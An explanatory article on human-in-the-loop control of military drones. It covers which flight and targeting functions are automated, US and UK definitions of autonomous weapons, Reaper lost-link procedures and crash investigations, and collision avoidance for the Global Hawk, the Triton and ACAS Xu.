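# Human-in-the-loop control of military unmanned systems: what is automated and what still needs an operator

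## Which functions are automated and which are kept for a person

Under human-in-the-loop control, a weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. This is the usual arrangement for armed unmanned systems, which consist of aircraft, ships, submarines or ground vehicles with no crew on board, and the control stations, radios and people that run them. The vehicles already do much of their work alone. Many hold their height and speed, follow a route, land, and head for home if the radio connection fails. In most cases, people still choose what to attack and decide whether to attack it.

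Older texts use the term "man in the loop". During the Obama administration, the American defence news outlet Breaking Defense quoted Colonel Stewart Hatfield, who worked on requirements for the US Army's armed drones, as promising, "We will always have a man in the loop." At the same event, James Laswell of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory said the worry behind such promises was whether anyone could regain control of a heavily armed aircraft whose onboard systems had malfunctioned.

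Automation has gone furthest in movement. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, catalogued 381 military systems with at least one automated function. Of these, 336 could move, and 277 of those could direct their own motion without an operator's direct involvement. The count excludes cruise missiles, torpedoes and other guided munitions, and SIPRI struggled to verify many entries. It is still a fair guide to which functions were most often automated at the time, but because it stops in April 2017, it is unreliable for estimating how much automation exists now.

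### The control link

The control link is the radio or satellite connection that carries commands to the vehicle and returns data such as the vehicle's position, condition and camera images. A ground antenna can reach the vehicle directly at short range, but at long range the signal goes through a satellite.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual since archived, gives an example of long-distance control. A Royal Air Force crew at a base in the UK operates a Reaper, a large armed American drone, over the Middle East. A fibre-optic cable connects their control station to a satellite ground station in Germany, and a satellite relays the signal to the aircraft. A separate crew at a Mediterranean airfield handles launch and recovery, partly because of the signal delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a high-orbit communications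 satellite and back down, and both the command and the returning picture have to make the trip. According to the manual, few countries can run such a network because it is complicated and expensive.

Every part of the link between a drone and its operator can fail. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power. The frequencies that carry video also travel in nearly straight lines, so a hill, a building or the curve of the earth can block them, and a drone that drops into a valley may lose its link. A satellite link can get around such obstacles, but the UK Ministry of Defence warns planners of thin satellite coverage and scarce bandwidth at high latitudes, solar activity that disturbs both the link and the Global Positioning System (GPS), and interference from allied equipment on the same frequency.

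A jammer deliberately floods the receiver with noise on the link's frequency. It doesn't have to be more powerful than the operator's transmitter, but its signal must be stronger at the receiver. Received power falls with the square of distance, so if the two transmitters have equal power and similar antennas, and the jammer is 10 kilometres from the drone while the operator is 100 kilometres away, the noise arrives a hundred times stronger than the command. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency partly offset this advantage.

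An enemy can also jam the satellite navigation signal that a drone uses to find its position. A drone can lose this signal without losing its link to the operator, and vice versa, so the British manual tells planners to prepare separately for the loss of control, sensor data and GPS.

When the control link fails, a condition called lost link, the vehicle follows instructions that people stored beforehand, such as to climb, circle or return to base. It can keep flying this way, but it cannot carry out an attack that needs a person's approval unless that approval came earlier. This is one of the main pressures on human-in-the-loop control, though American forces hardly felt it for years. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), written by a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that most experience with unmanned systems had come in skies that no enemy contested, and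 it listed jamming among the weaknesses that needed more attention.

### A mission, function by function

The military calls the steps from detecting something to attacking it the "kill chain". During a mission, an unmanned vehicle also has to move about safely. The table covers both sets of tasks and shows which are usually automated and which are kept for a person on armed unmanned vehicles, though individual models differ.

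| Function | Who usually does it | How it works, and where practice differs |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising flight | Machine | An autopilot continuously corrects attitude, height and speed. |
| Navigation | Machine, on a person's instructions | The vehicle follows a list of coordinates. Some newer types plan the route themselves within limits that a person sets. |
| Recovery after a fault or lost link | Machine | The vehicle follows a contingency route that people stored before or during the mission. |
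| Collision avoidance | Varies | Some vehicles sense obstacles and steer clear. For others, people keep the surrounding airspace empty or watch the vehicle directly. |
| Pointing sensors | Shared | A person decides where to look; software holds the camera on the spot. |
| Detecting and identifying objects | Shared | Software can flag and classify objects; a person usually confirms what they are. |
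| Selecting a target | Person | Exceptions include air-defence systems in automatic mode and some loitering munitions, single-use armed drones that wait over an area before they strike. |
| Authorising the attack | Person | A commander or crew decides under the rules of engagement. The exceptions are the same as for selection. |
| Releasing the weapon | Person commands, machine executes | Software may choose the exact moment of firing. |
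| Guiding the weapon | Mostly machine | The weapon homes on heat, a radar echo, an image or a coordinate. With laser guidance a person often keeps the beam on the target. |
| Aborting | Person | Possible before release as long as the link holds; after release, only if the weapon accepts new commands or a person is still guiding it. |

Flight functions are automated because automation has clear advantages. The UK Ministry of Defence says it lowers workload, improves reliability, speeds up decisions and frees operators to watch the most important parts of the mission. Software may also be better than a person at landing. SIPRI cites a study that found fewer accidents when software handled take-off and landing than when a remote pilot did. Five years earlier, the Defense Science Board had complained that American forces made too little use of working techniques such as automatic landing and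 automatic return after a loss of communications.

Most vehicles with "autonomous navigation" only follow coordinates that a person typed in, according to SIPRI. Even for the MQ-4C Triton, a large American surveillance drone that can plan its own route, an operator set the speed, altitude and objective. These methods suit the air and open sea, where there are few obstacles. On land, where the ground changes and people and vehicles move unpredictably, the systems of 2017 depended heavily on maps made in advance and were mostly limited to jobs such as patrolling a perimeter or carrying supplies.

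Identifying an object and selecting a target are separate functions. Software that labels a shape as a truck has identified it, but selection is the further step of choosing that truck to attack. A machine can do the first without the second, and Pentagon policy depends mainly on this distinction.

Guidance is an attack function that machines took over long ago. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces the practice to Fido, an American torpedo that used underwater microphones to find and follow German submarines. Fido first saw combat in May 1943, and Work counts eight decades of such weapons since.

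The evidence that people keep selection and authorisation is dated and not very firm. In March 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, gathered 21 states and 13 independent experts. One speaker said that autopilots had been autonomous for many years, while direct human control of target selection and attack remained the rule for the vast majority of weapons (ICRC, 2014). The same speaker thought that a weapon with full autonomy in both was already possible if its user accepted a high rate of failures and accidents, so keeping people in control was partly a choice even then. It is often hard to establish from outside how far people took part in a given attack today; Anews, a Turkish news outlet, noted in November 2026 that public information does not always show this.

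### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's place in an attack. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks by itself and nobody can intervene.

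*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one meant to engage, once activated, only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, pairs "semi-autonomous" with human in the loop and "autonomous" with human out of the loop. Human on the loop corresponds to a subclass of autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

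Work distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones by the order of events. A person selects the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it.

A weapon can be classed as semi-autonomous even if no person approves each target it hits. The CBU-105, an American bomb used in Iraq in 2003, glides to a group of vehicles that a person has picked and releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds and strikes a vehicle without further help. Work classes the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, although nobody approved an attack on any particular vehicle. The directive allows this for a discrete group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but does not count "any tank of this model" as a group.

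These definitions also depend on the operator's role and not, as the Congressional Research Service stresses, on how sophisticated the technology is. CAPTOR, an American sea mine of 1979, lay anchored in deep water, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it heard one. Work counts it as an autonomous weapon. British doctrine of 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, and called anything that followed fixed rules "automated". Under that definition, CAPTOR would be automated, and the manual could state that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Two governments can therefore disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist even if they agree about what each machine does. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 commentary in Just Security, complains that people routinely confuse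 even the American terms with one another.

### One strike, two answers

In a British Reaper strike, as the UK Ministry of Defence describes it, the airfield crew launches the aircraft and hands it to the mission crew, who may be at Waddington in eastern England. The aircraft then circles for hours, mostly without anyone moving a control stick, while the autopilot holds its height and speed and the camera stays on the area the crew has chosen.

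During an attack, the crew watches a vehicle, compares what they see with the intelligence they have, and can take legal advice. They decide whether the vehicle is a lawful target and whether civilians are too close. Someone with the authority approves the shot, and the pilot fires. If the missile is laser-guided, the sensor operator keeps a laser on the vehicle and the missile steers itself to the reflected spot. If a child walks into view, the operator can still move the spot, and the missile will follow it if enough flight time remains. The aircraft stays afterwards so the crew can assess the damage.

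The Reaper's flight is highly automated, but people must choose the target and fire. If the control link fails an hour before the shot, the aircraft continues along its stored route and the strike does not take place.

This aircraft therefore has two "levels of autonomy", and averaging them would not describe it. Engineers spent years building scales that ran from full human control to full independence. The Defense Science Board reviewed many of these studies, all funded by the Pentagon, and advised the department to abandon the effort. The board objected that a scale wrongly implies that a vehicle stays at one level for an entire mission. In practice, some functions may need a person while others run alone, and the split changes between take-off, transit and attack. It also differs by rank, since the person steering the vehicle, the team leader who revises the plan and the commander who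 judges the overall situation can each hand different tasks to a computer. A scale also draws attention to the computer and away from the division of work between computer and operator, which is what a designer has to decide.

SIPRI reached much the same view when it looked at the diplomatic debate. It found that states had become stuck in a complicated argument about the level at which a whole system becomes autonomous, when their legal and ethical concerns were about particular functions.

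Considering each function separately also has a weakness, because the functions depend on one another. A person can have full control of the selection row in the table and still choose only among the things that the detection row has supplied. SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s, combined reports from many radars, produced tracks of incoming aircraft and showed its operators which defences could reach them. The operators gave the order, but they could not choose an aircraft that was missing from the picture the computer had assembled.

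### "Critical functions" and "critical decisions"

The usual term for the functions that matter most, "critical functions", comes from the ICRC's work around its 2014 meeting. There was no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, so the ICRC adopted a working one. It covers weapons that can independently select and attack targets, meaning they have autonomy in the critical functions of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking them. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), presented to a meeting of government experts, excludes weapons whose critical functions a human operator controls remotely. The Reaper strike is therefore outside its scope, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does.

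The list of critical functions varies. The same report sometimes shortens it to selecting and attacking, which is now the common usage. The difference matters because many weapons track targets automatically after a person has chosen them, and the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly permits that. SIPRI used a broader list that included searching, detecting and identifying, so its "autonomy in critical functions" covers systems that cannot fire by themselves. A later position paper, ICRC (2022), drops the longer list and refers to weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description of the type of target.

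The UK Ministry of Defence says it coined "remotely piloted" in 2011 to emphasise human involvement in all critical decisions during a mission. The term "critical decisions" is loose enough to cover a change of route, a new surveillance task or a diversion to another airfield, as well as the firing of a missile. For an armed aircraft, an assurance that people make the critical decisions therefore leaves open whether a person selects the target and approves the attack.

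## The Reaper drone when its control link fails

The Reaper, or MQ-9, is a propeller-driven aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan that can fly for more than 30 hours. General Atomics, its manufacturer, developed it from the smaller MQ-1 Predator and also calls it the Predator B. Both can carry laser-guided missiles. American investigators have published reports on many Reaper and Predator crashes, some with events timed to the second.

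### Crew and links

A Reaper or Predator normally has a crew of two, who sit at nearly identical consoles in a ground control station. In the U.S. Air Force, the pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, while the sensor operator works the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles. Under the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), a manual for Reaper crews, one pilot may fly alone during the quieter parts of a flight. On long missions, crews take turns, changing one seat at a time so that someone is always watching the aircraft. Each newcomer's briefing must cover the contingency route.

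Traditionally a launch and recovery crew at the airfield handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and a mission crew, often in Nevada, does the rest by satellite.

Each control link has an uplink that carries commands and a downlink that returns pictures and flight data. A Reaper starts its contingency route only when it loses the uplink, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* into a crash in May 2017. If only the downlink fails, the crew can no longer see what the aircraft is doing, but the aircraft still accepts commands.

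Some Reapers can now take off and land automatically while a crew supervises by satellite. According to the 2023 manual, this method is being introduced gradually alongside the older one, and crews need a "mindset shift" to use it. Handing control back to a person can be dangerous. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* describes a Reaper whose pilot switched off the automatic system just after take-off and did not begin to add power for 22 seconds. The aircraft hit the ground 44 seconds after leaving the runway.

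### A lost link, minute by minute

Before take-off, people choose a heading, an altitude and a chain of waypoints for a contingency route and load them into the aircraft. They can change this plan during the flight as long as the link works. The Air Force calls it the "emergency mission".

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the timings for one Predator B that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. Settings on military Reapers may differ, and the software may have changed since 2006.

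The U.S. Air Force reported that when a Reaper lost its uplink on a runway in August 2023, the crew heard a loud beep, saw a red message reading "LOS uplink-LOST" and watched the camera switch from daylight to infrared.

The aircraft responds to a lost link without anyone having to confirm the failure. The Predator B of 2006 turned to its stored heading, went to full power and climbed for 51 seconds at 105 knots. It skipped this climb if it was already above the stored altitude or within 200 feet of it. The computer then created a waypoint at the stored altitude, 2.5 nautical miles from where the procedure had begun. The aircraft went on to the next step once it had reached both the waypoint and the altitude, or after 30 minutes if it had not.

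The aircraft was then to follow its stored waypoints. Its flight authorisation called for it to fly to a holding point, stay there for 30 minutes, move to the next point towards its base, and repeat this until it reached restricted airspace near the airfield. The holds gave the crew time to reconnect. A fixed pattern also lets air traffic controllers predict where the aircraft will go, if they have the current route. Some drones now switch their transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar, to code 7400 when they lose the link. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a guide on a flight-training website, explains that controllers then look up the agreed procedure and coordinate with others so that the drone can follow it.

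Meanwhile the crew works through an emergency checklist. They may restart equipment, change consoles or try a second control station. When a Predator disappeared from its crew's screens on 4 September 2017, the crew also asked radar operators and a nearby fighter to look for it along its contingency route, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*.

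If the link returns, the crew takes over and brings the aircraft home. The Predator B of 2006 could not land without the link, so if the connection stayed down, the aircraft would fly until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route.

If a console freezes or the downlink fails, crews sometimes switch off the ground transmitter to cut the link and force the aircraft onto its contingency route. This makes sense only if the aircraft can still fly and the stored route is good.

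### A strike, step by step

A strike needs a working link at every step up to the release of the missile. The table shows the usual division of decisions, though the details vary with the operation and the rules of engagement.

| Step | Who decides or acts | If the link fails at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Searching an area | A commander sets the task; the crew positions the aircraft and points the camera. | The crew loses the picture, and the aircraft leaves on its contingency route. |
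| Identifying a target | The crew, usually with intelligence analysts. | The crew must find and identify the target again. |
| Approving the attack | A commander with the necessary authority. Near friendly troops, a controller on the ground often gives the final clearance. | The crew cannot act on the approval. |
| Releasing the missile | The pilot. | The command does not reach the aircraft, and the missile stays on the wing. |
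| Guiding the missile | The sensor operator, who keeps the laser on the target. | The operator can no longer move the laser spot. |
| Assessing the damage | The crew and analysts. | They need another aircraft or must wait for the link. |

An approval to attack can also go out of date while the link is down. If a crew has permission to attack a parked truck and loses the link for 20 minutes, the truck may have a different driver or children standing beside it when the picture returns. The crew has to check again before anyone relies on the earlier approval.

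Weapons that the crew has not released stay on the aircraft, so an armed drone that never returns can leave a live missile on the ground for somebody to find. A Predator carrying one Hellfire, a laser-guided missile, lost contact with its control station on 20 April 2009 and crashed. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) records that the wreckage was recovered the next day. Another Predator with a Hellfire crashed in Afghanistan that September after a mechanical failure, and friendly ground forces destroyed the wreckage, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2010).

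If the link fails while a laser-guided missile is in flight, the missile's path depends on where the laser points afterward. If the camera turret keeps tracking the target by itself, the missile may still hit, but the sensor operator can no longer steer it away from a person who walks into view. If the laser drifts or switches off, the missile may miss. There seems to be no public account of which of these a Reaper is built to do.

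### Nogales, 25 April 2006

The Predator B that the NTSB described was patrolling the Mexican border at night when it crashed in the desert about 10 nautical miles north-west of the airport at Nogales, Arizona. It came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

The pilot's console froze, so the pilot decided to fly from the second console, where a Border Patrol agent had been operating the camera. The control station had logged 16 such freezes since the previous December. One lever had a different function on each console. The camera operator used it to adjust the lens opening and usually kept it in the middle position, which locked the setting. For the pilot, that position cut off the engine's fuel.

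The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before switching consoles, but he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. Control passed to the second console at 03:32:57, and a warning that the engine had stopped appeared four seconds later. Every fault triggered the same alarm tone, so a technician who heard it thought the aircraft had lost its backup satellite connection.

The pilot saw the aircraft losing height and did not know why. The crew then switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its contingency route and climb. Telemetry and radar data showed that it began the route, but without an engine it could only glide. It soon sank too low for the direct radio link. The aircraft had also shut down its transponder and backup satellite connection to save the battery, and its automatic ignition could not work without the satellite connection.

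The second console had been working all along. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem. The contingency route could not restart it, so by cutting the link the crew gave up their only way to save the aircraft.

A Reaper crew in the Middle East kept its control link when the aircraft's engine failed in 2025. The U.S. Air Force found that the aircraft automatically tried to restart the engine five seconds after the failure and again moments later. The crew then tried manually, but the engine did not restart. White (2026) reported in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that the crew flew the aircraft without power for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing, and that U.S. forces then destroyed it.

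The Nogales contingency route was also set too low. The pilot who set up the mission had entered an altitude of 9,000 feet, and nobody increased it when the aircraft moved to a patrol area that needed a higher one. The border agency had permission to fly between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, in airspace that controllers kept clear of most other traffic. Even with a working engine, the aircraft could have descended out of that airspace.

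The lower altitude would also have made it harder to reconnect, because the distance to the radio horizon grows with the square root of height. Over level ground at sea level, descending from 15,000 to 9,000 feet shortens that distance by about 23 per cent. The loss is greater in high country, where less of the aircraft's altitude is height above the antenna. That same month, the aviation authorities had raised the patrol altitude from 13,000 to 15,000 feet to preserve the direct link.

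The NTSB found no standard, safety-based method for choosing the waypoints. A contractor had picked them using a satellite-image website where some pictures were up to three years old, and the border agency checked them on the same site. Pilots did not know what path the aircraft would first take after losing its link. Controllers had not received the latest route changes and expected the aircraft to return the way it had several times before. The plan also included no safe place to crash, so the board asked the agency to add one.

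### The Reaper shot down in 2009

On 13 September 2009, US forces lost control of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force statement *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* confirms that the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. A crewed American aircraft then "took proactive measures to down" it over a remote part of the north, and the drone hit a mountainside.

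Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) describes a missile strike that the official statement omits. The article relays a New York Times report on military documents released by WikiLeaks. In this account, the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control had failed. An F-15E fighter from Bagram airfield hit the drone's engine with a missile, and the controllers then regained the link and steered the drone into the mountain. The Air Force's statement is good evidence that it deliberately brought the Reaper down, but the details depend on a secondhand account of leaked documents.

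The Air Force statement does not explain why the contingency route did not turn the drone around. The route may have led the wrong way, or the aircraft may never have started to follow it. Either way, the automatic recovery did not keep an armed aircraft away from a foreign border, and commanders had to send a crewed fighter after it.

Flying near a border is difficult even when a drone's contingency route works. The RQ-4D Phoenix, a large surveillance drone that flies much higher than the Reaper, often needs a turning radius of more than five miles. If its main link fails, it tries several backup links in turn while still following the pilot's last instruction, which may take it towards the border. In *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* (2021), Brigadier General Houston Cantwell, who commanded NATO's RQ-4D force that year, describes switching the backups off near a border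 so that the aircraft starts its stored turn away as soon as the main link fails.

### Why recovery can be automated, and how it fails

Recovery can be automated because there is usually a safe default that planners can specify before take-off. A drone that is high up, with fuel and working instruments, can climb, keep away from towns and wait where it is likely to reconnect. Planners know the terrain and the location of the base in advance, and the aircraft can measure its position and height. Because nobody is on board, a crash in an empty area destroys only the aircraft.

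An attack depends on facts planners cannot know in advance, such as who is in a vehicle and who is standing next to it. If the link fails, the safe default is to keep the weapons on the aircraft. Pentagon policy also limits what such weapons may attack when communications are lost.

It is hard to work out how often contingency routes succeed, because accident boards investigate crashes, and a Reaper that loses its link for ten minutes and then reconnects does not appear in their reports. The reports do show which parts of the method are weak. The earlier recoveries at Nogales show that the method can work. Cantwell tells pilots to assume that every link will fail at some point.

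The contingency route stored on a Reaper can be out of date. On 6 May 2017 a mission crew handed a Reaper to a launch and recovery crew in the Middle East, and the new pilot tried to replace the mission crew's contingency route with a local one. The only confirmation of the change is a message that appears briefly on one of the pilot's screens, and the checklist did not require anyone to look for it. The pilot remembered seeing the message, and a recording shows it once, but the investigators concluded that the new route had never reached the aircraft.

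As the Reaper approached the runway, high-power transmissions from another Reaper on the ground drowned out its downlink. The crew could no longer see what the aircraft was doing, and about a minute later they cut the uplink, as their emergency procedure required. The aircraft then followed its old route, away from the airfield. That route had more waypoints than the aircraft had fuel to reach, because the mission crew had not deleted any before the handover. The mission crew could not take control because the local pilot had already switched off the aircraft's satellite modem to get ahead on the landing checklist. The Reaper crashed two hours and 13 minutes after it lost the downlink.

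Crews can also choose the wrong destination. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* covers a Reaper that was running on its battery after a malfunction. The crew decided to crash it into the sea near an American vessel. They set it to circle there shortly before the battery died and the connection failed. Investigators found that until then, the crew could have saved the aircraft by setting its contingency route to return to base.

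Faulty equipment can stop an aircraft from following a correctly planned route. On 7 January 2016, a Predator flew towards the wrong waypoint at the wrong altitude after a computer memory fault, and gradually descended into the ground. The U.S. Air Force concluded that the fault had probably corrupted the stored instructions. *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a Reaper that began a sound route home and avoided populated areas, but its navigation systems had failed and its autopilot was receiving false information about which way up the aircraft was. It rolled upside down and crashed.

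Crews may be wrong about whether the aircraft has lost its link. In March 2016 a Predator crew believed that both directions of the link had failed and that the aircraft had switched to its contingency route. The U.S. Air Force found that the uplink had returned, so the aircraft was taking commands from a console whose throttle was at idle.

Some losses have no known cause. On 4 September 2017, a Predator disappeared after losing its link within a minute of a crew change. It had been flying at 13,000 feet and was apparently working normally. Searchers never found it, and investigators could not establish why the link failed or whether the aircraft began its contingency route.

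Several of these crashes happened because people had not kept the stored instructions up to date. In Cantwell's example, if a pilot programs a drone to hold for three hours before it returns, and it loses its link with two hours of fuel left, it will hold until the engine stops. Engineers could add sensors and software to keep a drone inside a border or away from enemy missiles, but he writes that each addition costs millions of dollars to build and certify, and that "keeping a human in the loop is often less expensive."

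## Collision avoidance on planned routes in the air and at sea

A stored route keeps a drone on course but has no information about other aircraft or ships that may cross it. The RQ-4 Global Hawk and the MQ-4C Triton, two unarmed American surveillance aircraft, fly stored routes with little help but still depend heavily on people to avoid traffic. Engineers have built software that can take over this job too, and its mathematics is public.

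### Flying by editing the plan

The Global Hawk is a jet that cruises above 50,000 feet on missions of up to 30 hours. The US Navy's Triton is a related aircraft adapted for watching the sea. A Global Hawk pilot uses a keyboard and mouse instead of a control stick, and the aircraft follows its mission plan until the pilot intervenes. *Global Hawk Operational Overview*, an undated briefing by Molinari, an Air Force pilot, lists six commands for intervening.

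| Command | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| On-track control | Stays on the planned route at a new altitude or airspeed. |
| Override control | Flies the heading, altitude and airspeed that the pilot enters, climbing or descending at up to 1,600 feet per minute. |
| Suspend | Circles in a preprogrammed oval holding pattern. |
| Go to | Flies to a chosen waypoint and resumes the plan from there. |
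| Return to base | Follows a stored contingency route home. |
| Land | Joins the planned approach. If the aircraft has already passed the start of the approach, the command also blocks an automatic go-around. |

Three of these commands (suspend, go to and land) do not guarantee that the aircraft will clear the terrain, presumably because a detour may cross ground that nobody checked when planning the route. The aircraft also has no way to recover from an extreme attitude, such as a steep unintended roll. Its designers expected the autopilot never to get into one. If it does, the pilot can only wait or end the flight.

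NATO's version of the RQ-4 lands itself and breaks off the approach if its navigation, approach angle or fuel balance seems wrong. Cantwell describes pilots turning off this automatic break-off when ice forms during the descent, because climbing away and circling would keep the aircraft in icing conditions. He also lists things the aircraft does not monitor adequately by itself, including borders, enemy threats, fuel and failing equipment. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026) makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. It allows one pilot to fly alone when nobody needs to run the sensors.

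### How a Global Hawk or Triton stays clear of traffic

Pilots in a cockpit can see other aircraft and steer away from them, which aviation rules call "see and avoid". A Global Hawk crew member told U.S. Air Forces Central that the crew must follow the traffic and radar information closely because "we are unable to see and avoid".

Air traffic controllers do much of the work of keeping unmanned aircraft clear of other traffic. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved routine Global Hawk flights in 2003, crews had to file preprogrammed flight plans. The pilot's voice travels by satellite to the aircraft, which transmits it to controllers by radio as if the pilot were on board (Route Fifty, *Global Hawk OKed for U.S. flights*, 2003). Under the 2026 manual, crews must still comply with FAA certificates in American airspace and host-nation agreements abroad, and the sensor operator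 helps the pilot monitor the airspace.

The Global Hawk gets much of its protection from cruising far above most other aircraft, so the danger of collision is greatest early in the climb and late in the descent. *Helping Global Hawk Fly With the Rest of Us*, from the American research organisation MITRE, describes a study of these phases around Beale Air Force Base in California. The difficult traffic there was hang gliders, balloons and light aircraft without a working transponder, whose pilots rely on sight to avoid other aircraft. Closing the airspace around a base to this traffic works for a short climb but is a poor solution for a whole country.

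Germany cancelled Euro Hawk, its version of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, in May 2013 after spending more than €500 million. The Local's *Germany kills 'Euro Hawk' drone programme* (2013) cites German press reports that Europe's aviation regulator would certify flights only over unpopulated areas, because the aircraft had no anti-collision system to protect airliners. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the plans had relied on a ground control centre instead. Defense Industry Daily's *RQ-4 Euro Hawk UAV* suggests that the aircraft did have some collision avoidance and still faced an uncertain certification bill of €600 million, so the lack of an anti-collision system may not fully explain the cancellation.

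The Triton flies over open ocean, where air traffic controllers often have no radar coverage. International law requires military aircraft to fly with "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft, and their crews have to meet that duty themselves when they are away from air traffic control. The Navy wanted a radar on the Triton that could find aircraft whose transponders were missing or switched off, but AIN's *No Clear Plan for Triton 'Due Regard' Radar, Navy Says* (2014) reported that the Navy had not solved the technical problems.

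The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, noted in its 2015 report that development of the MQ-4C Triton's collision-avoidance radar had stopped and that the Navy was considering procedures as a substitute. A test then showed that the Triton could not keep the prescribed separation on its own, and DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton Unmanned Aircraft System* still listed this deficiency in 2018. By 2019 the Navy had an "alternative means of compliance" for the aircraft's early flights, and DOT&E listed a collision-avoidance radar among the upgrades planned for after the Triton entered service.

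Seapower (2021) reported that Northrop Grumman, the Triton's manufacturer, had announced a contract to develop a sense-and-avoid system for the aircraft. There appears to be no published test result for the finished system. DOT&E's report for 2025, *MQ-4C Triton*, does not mention collision avoidance, and it notes that the Navy has kept fielding new versions without operational testing. NATO nevertheless plans to buy the aircraft for maritime surveillance, according to *NATO to add up to five Northrop Grumman Triton drones* (Yaylali, 2026).

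According to Shephard Media's *'Sense-and-avoid' DRR flies on Predator B*, General Atomics fitted a Predator B, a large military drone, with an air-to-air radar and the collision-avoidance system that airliners use, and claimed that the drone carried out avoidance manoeuvres by itself.

### How ACAS Xu chooses a manoeuvre

That airliner system, TCAS, uses fixed rules. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines, assumes the pilot will take five seconds to respond, and recommends the gentlest climb or descent that leaves enough room. It has prevented collisions, but it raises many needless alarms in crowded airspace, and changing one rule can have effects elsewhere that are hard to predict. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews its successor, ACAS X, which has a version for larger drones called ACAS Xu.

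Engineers describe an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices under uncertainty in which the chance of each next situation depends only on the present situation and the action chosen. The part of ACAS Xu that recommends turns describes each situation with seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous recommendation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists five possible recommendations: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn. ACAS Xu also works out climb and descent recommendations in a similar way.

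Computers solve the problem long before the flight by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the encounter and works backwards:

Qₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Vₖ(s) = the smallest value of Qₖ(s, a) over all actions a

The symbols mean the following:

- k is the number of time steps left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.
- s is the current state, and a is a possible action, such as a weak left turn.
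- C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action. Issuing a recommendation costs a little, and so does strengthening or reversing one.
- s′ is a possible next state, and Σ adds up the terms for all of them.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s.
- Vₖ₋₁(s′) is the lowest expected cost from that next state onwards.
- Qₖ(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a now and the best actions afterwards.

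The calculation begins with V₀(s), which is a very large cost if the aircraft are too close at the end and zero otherwise. Katz and colleagues present the same method but maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, which only reverses the signs.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for a turn. One step before the end, in some state s, the risk of collision is 5 per cent if the vehicle does nothing and 1 per cent if it turns. The average penalty is therefore 50 for doing nothing and 10 + 10 = 20 for turning. The best action is to turn, and V₁(s) is 20.

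In a state one step earlier, doing nothing leads to s with a probability of 30 per cent and otherwise to safety. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 20 = 6. Turning immediately has a penalty of at least 10, even if it removes all danger, so waiting is the better choice. These numbers are invented, but the real tables contain the same pattern. When another aircraft is near the same height and could pass either above or below, the vertical logic may wait until that aircraft's direction is clearer. The tables also give the lowest penalty to recommending nothing when no manoeuvre can prevent the collision.

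The model accounts for human behaviour by treating the other aircraft's acceleration as random and using a probability distribution for the pilot's response time.

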